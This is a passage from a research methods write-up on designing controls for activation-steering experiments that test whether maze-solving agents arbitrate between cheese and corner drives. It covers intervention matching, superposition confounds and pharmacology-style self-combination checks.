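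| Test agents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.68 |
| Control agents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.32 |

The overall excess is 0.36, but it disappears when the team compares forks where the two groups start with similar log odds.

If the corner drive suppresses the cheese drive, arbitration itself weakens the test agents' preference for cheese. Matching the starting log odds by requiring a strong preference in both groups could then select the forks where arbitration is least active. The team should instead plot the interaction against the starting log odds in each group, compare the two curves over the range they share, and report how many forks fall outside it. If the excess is much smaller after matching, the starting point may explain it, or matching may have removed the most informative forks.

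It is also hard to match the agents on both skill and training time. Cheese-only agents may learn faster than agents that receive the same reward but have mostly seen cheese in the corner. If all agents train for the same number of steps, the groups may differ in skill. If training stops at the same success rate, they will differ in how long they have trained, which matters because networks can learn interactions long after their basic performance has leveled off. The simplest check is to save every network at several points in training and see whether the excess depends on the stopping rule.

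### Making interventions equally strong

Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. Yap found that a vector's length did not predict when it would break the model. At triple strength, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, and the model still used tools in 74% of scenarios. The deference vector at triple strength was smaller, at 10.2 times, but it stopped all tool use.

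Alternatively, the team could scale the steering vector to each network. They would measure how much the network's activations change when cheese appears in a maze and give the vector that length. This keeps the intervention close in size to a change that occurs in the network without steering.

The steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Scaled down to the natural size, they had less than 2% of the reference effect in both models. Two interventions that do almost nothing will usually show almost no interaction, so scaling to the natural size could make both the test agents and the controls look additive. The maze network is more promising because its cheese vector worked at its natural size.

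The other option is the equal-effect rule from the original design, where each vector alone changes the log odds by one unit. The vectors may then have to be much longer in some networks than in others. Suppose A and B both push the same internal quantity. In a sensitive network, a total push of *x* changes the log odds by 0.95*x* + 0.05*x*². An insensitive network could have the same quadratic term but a much smaller linear term, so that the same push changes the log odds by 0.05*x* + 0.05*x*².

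| Matching rule | Network | Length of each vector | Effect of each alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Sensitive | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Equal length | Insensitive | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equal effect | Sensitive | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Equal effect | Insensitive | 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

When the interventions have equal lengths, the two networks show equal interactions, but the separate effects differ tenfold. Matching the separate effects instead makes the interaction 16 times as large in the insensitive network, even though neither network has a second drive. If the control agents are less sensitive to B because they have little use for the corner, matching by effect could inflate the baseline and hide arbitration in the test agents.

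Matching by effect still seems the better main rule, because it ensures that both interventions change the agent's choice. The team should combine it with an upper limit on length, such as twice the natural change, and report how many networks in each group could not reach the required effect within that limit. A large difference between the groups would mean that the comparison includes only an unusual part of one of them.

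Some vectors also have no single correct strength, because a separate effect that rises and then falls can be the same at several strengths. Yap's model used no tools in 38% of scenarios without steering, 58% with the tool-use vector at double strength, and 26% at triple strength. A rule fixed in advance, such as using the smallest of these strengths, would stop the team from choosing the one that gives the most interesting interaction.

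### Networks with fewer features

A control agent with a simpler task, such as a cheese-only agent, may represent fewer features. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. With fewer features, the control agent could have less overlap, so two interventions would be less likely to disturb the same features. The control agents would then understate the baseline, and some of the excess interaction in the test agents would come from their greater overlap.

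Overlap alone does not create an interaction. If the rest of the network were linear, the effects of two overlapping vectors would still add up exactly. Suppose instead that the log odds include a term *c*‖*x*‖², where *x* is the list of activations and *c* is a constant. Adding vectors *v*_A and *v*_B then gives

I = *c*(‖*x* + *v*_A + *v*_B‖² − ‖*x* + *v*_A‖² − ‖*x* + *v*_B‖² + ‖*x*‖²) = 2*c* *v*_A · *v*_B

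The dot product *v*_A · *v*_B is zero for perpendicular vectors and grows with their overlap. With *c* = 0.5 and vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.05 gives an interaction of 0.05, and a cosine similarity of 0.2 gives 0.2.

How a network uses its features also matters. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the "effective interference" between two features as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when both are active. If that average product is 1, two features with an overlap of 0.05 that are active together half the time have an effective interference of 0.025. This is 50 times the effective interference of two features with the same average product and an overlap of 0.5 that are active together once in a thousand cases.

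Costa and Tolooshams studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express another network's activations as a combination of a few features. In the most constrained kind, training pushes features that are often active together toward perpendicular directions, but features that are rarely active together can still overlap. With fewer constraints, even features that are often active together may keep some overlap.

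If agents behave similarly, the bias could go in either direction. Test agents might learn to keep cheese and corner features apart because they often use both at once, while control agents don't need to. The relevant features could then overlap more in the control agents, even though those agents have fewer features in total. This is speculative, since Costa and Tolooshams did not study agents or compare networks trained on simple and complex tasks.

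The team can measure the angle between the cheese and corner vectors in each network and check whether it accounts for the excess. It can also train both groups at several network widths. If crowding causes the excess, the excess should shrink as the networks get wider. But a wider network may learn different goals, so the team would have to repeat the goal checks at each width.

A more direct solution is to train the control agents with an extra output that predicts the distance to the corner and has no effect on the mouse's reward. The controls would then have to represent the corner without being rewarded for reaching it, which might give intervention B something to act on. However, training the extra output could have unintended effects because it changes layers that the policy also uses, so the test agents should have the same output and prediction task.

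### Applying one intervention twice

Many of these mismatches disappear if the team uses the test agent as its own control. One way to do this is to adapt the sham combination check from pharmacology. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* describes it as a laboratory mistake in which a researcher intends to add a second drug but accidentally adds another dose of the first.

If one dose of a drug produces half of its maximum effect, Bliss independence predicts that two doses will produce 75%. Two doses might actually produce 67% if the drug's dose-response curve is shallow, or 89% if it is steep. The drug would then appear antagonistic with itself if the curve is shallow and synergistic if it is steep. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* found this dependence on steepness in simulations. It notes that researchers often use the spread of scores from drugs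 combined with themselves to set the threshold for calling a score synergy or antagonism.

In the maze, the team would add the cheese vector at double strength and calculate

I(AA) = Y(AA) − 2Y(A) + Y(0)

Any interaction here must come from how the network responds to one vector as that vector gets stronger. The team would do the same for the corner vector and compare the results with I(AB), the interaction between the two vectors.

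Vectors A and B may both act through a single internal quantity, which a curve that always rises converts into log odds. If A and B have the same effect alone, they must then shift the quantity by the same amount. Applying A twice, B twice or both together shifts it by the same total, so all three interactions are equal. If the interactions clearly differ, the team can reject this explanation without training any control agents. The argument also works for a rectified linear unit, as long as neither vector alone pushes the unit into its flat part.

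The comparison is less useful for other mechanisms, as these invented agents show:

| Agent | A twice | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, one bent output curve | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One goal, two backup pathways | 0 | −2.0 |
| Two separate bent curves, added together | 1.0 | 0 |
| Arbitration that removes a third of A's effect | 0 | 0.5 |

In the agent with backup pathways, switching off the same pathway a second time has no further effect, but switching off both pathways removes the behavior, so the difference between the columns is large even though the agent has only one goal. In the agent with two separate curves, the vectors don't interact, so subtracting the interaction of A with itself would produce a spurious result of −1.0. A difference between the columns is therefore weak evidence of arbitration on its own.

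The check has critics in pharmacology too. *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* warns that requiring every measure to find no interaction between a drug and itself introduces a bias that depends on how steep the dose-response curve is. Two doses of one drug compete for the same binding sites, but two different drugs may not. Likewise, adding the cheese vector twice necessarily affects the same units both times, while the cheese and corner vectors may affect different units.

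The check works better with interventions whose strength can vary. Switching off a unit twice is the same as switching it off once, so the formula would return the intervention's effect with its sign reversed. Doubling a vector pushes the network further than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length, by a factor of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The team should therefore repeat the comparison with a weaker version of A, so that both combined pushes have the same length.

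The random-vector check from the original design is another control inside the test agent, but its result depends on how the team matches the vectors. If only very long random vectors can match the corner vector's effect, they may disturb the network so much that real arbitration looks ordinary by comparison. Equal-length vectors avoid this problem, but they may be a demanding comparison in one network and have almost no effect in another, as with Llama and Qwen.

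Controls inside the test agent hold its weights, competence, experience and crowding of features constant. They can also be used on a large language model that only its developer can retrain. But they cannot show what a network trained toward one goal would have done. Backup pathways and trade-offs within a single utility function can both produce an interaction that is specific to A and B, and only separate agents can show how often single-objective training leads to such pathways and trade-offs. Measuring how much the interaction varies between training seeds also requires separate agents.

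The two kinds of control can work together. For each network, the team could calculate

D = I(AB) − [I(AA) + I(BB)] / 2

and then compare the average value of D in the test and control agents. Suppose I(AB) averages −0.9 in the test agents and −0.5 in the controls, as before, while the interactions of the vectors with themselves average −0.6 and −0.4. D is then −0.3 in the test agents and −0.1 in the controls, for an excess of −0.2. The other half of the original excess of −0.4 would reflect a difference in how the two groups respond to stronger doses of each vector.

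This calculation takes six passes through the network at each fork instead of four, which adds little computation compared with training more agents. But it overcorrects if the cheese and corner vectors act through separate curves, so the team should report both D and the original excess. If the two measures disagree, the team could vary the strengths of A and B independently to find out whether the vectors share a curve.
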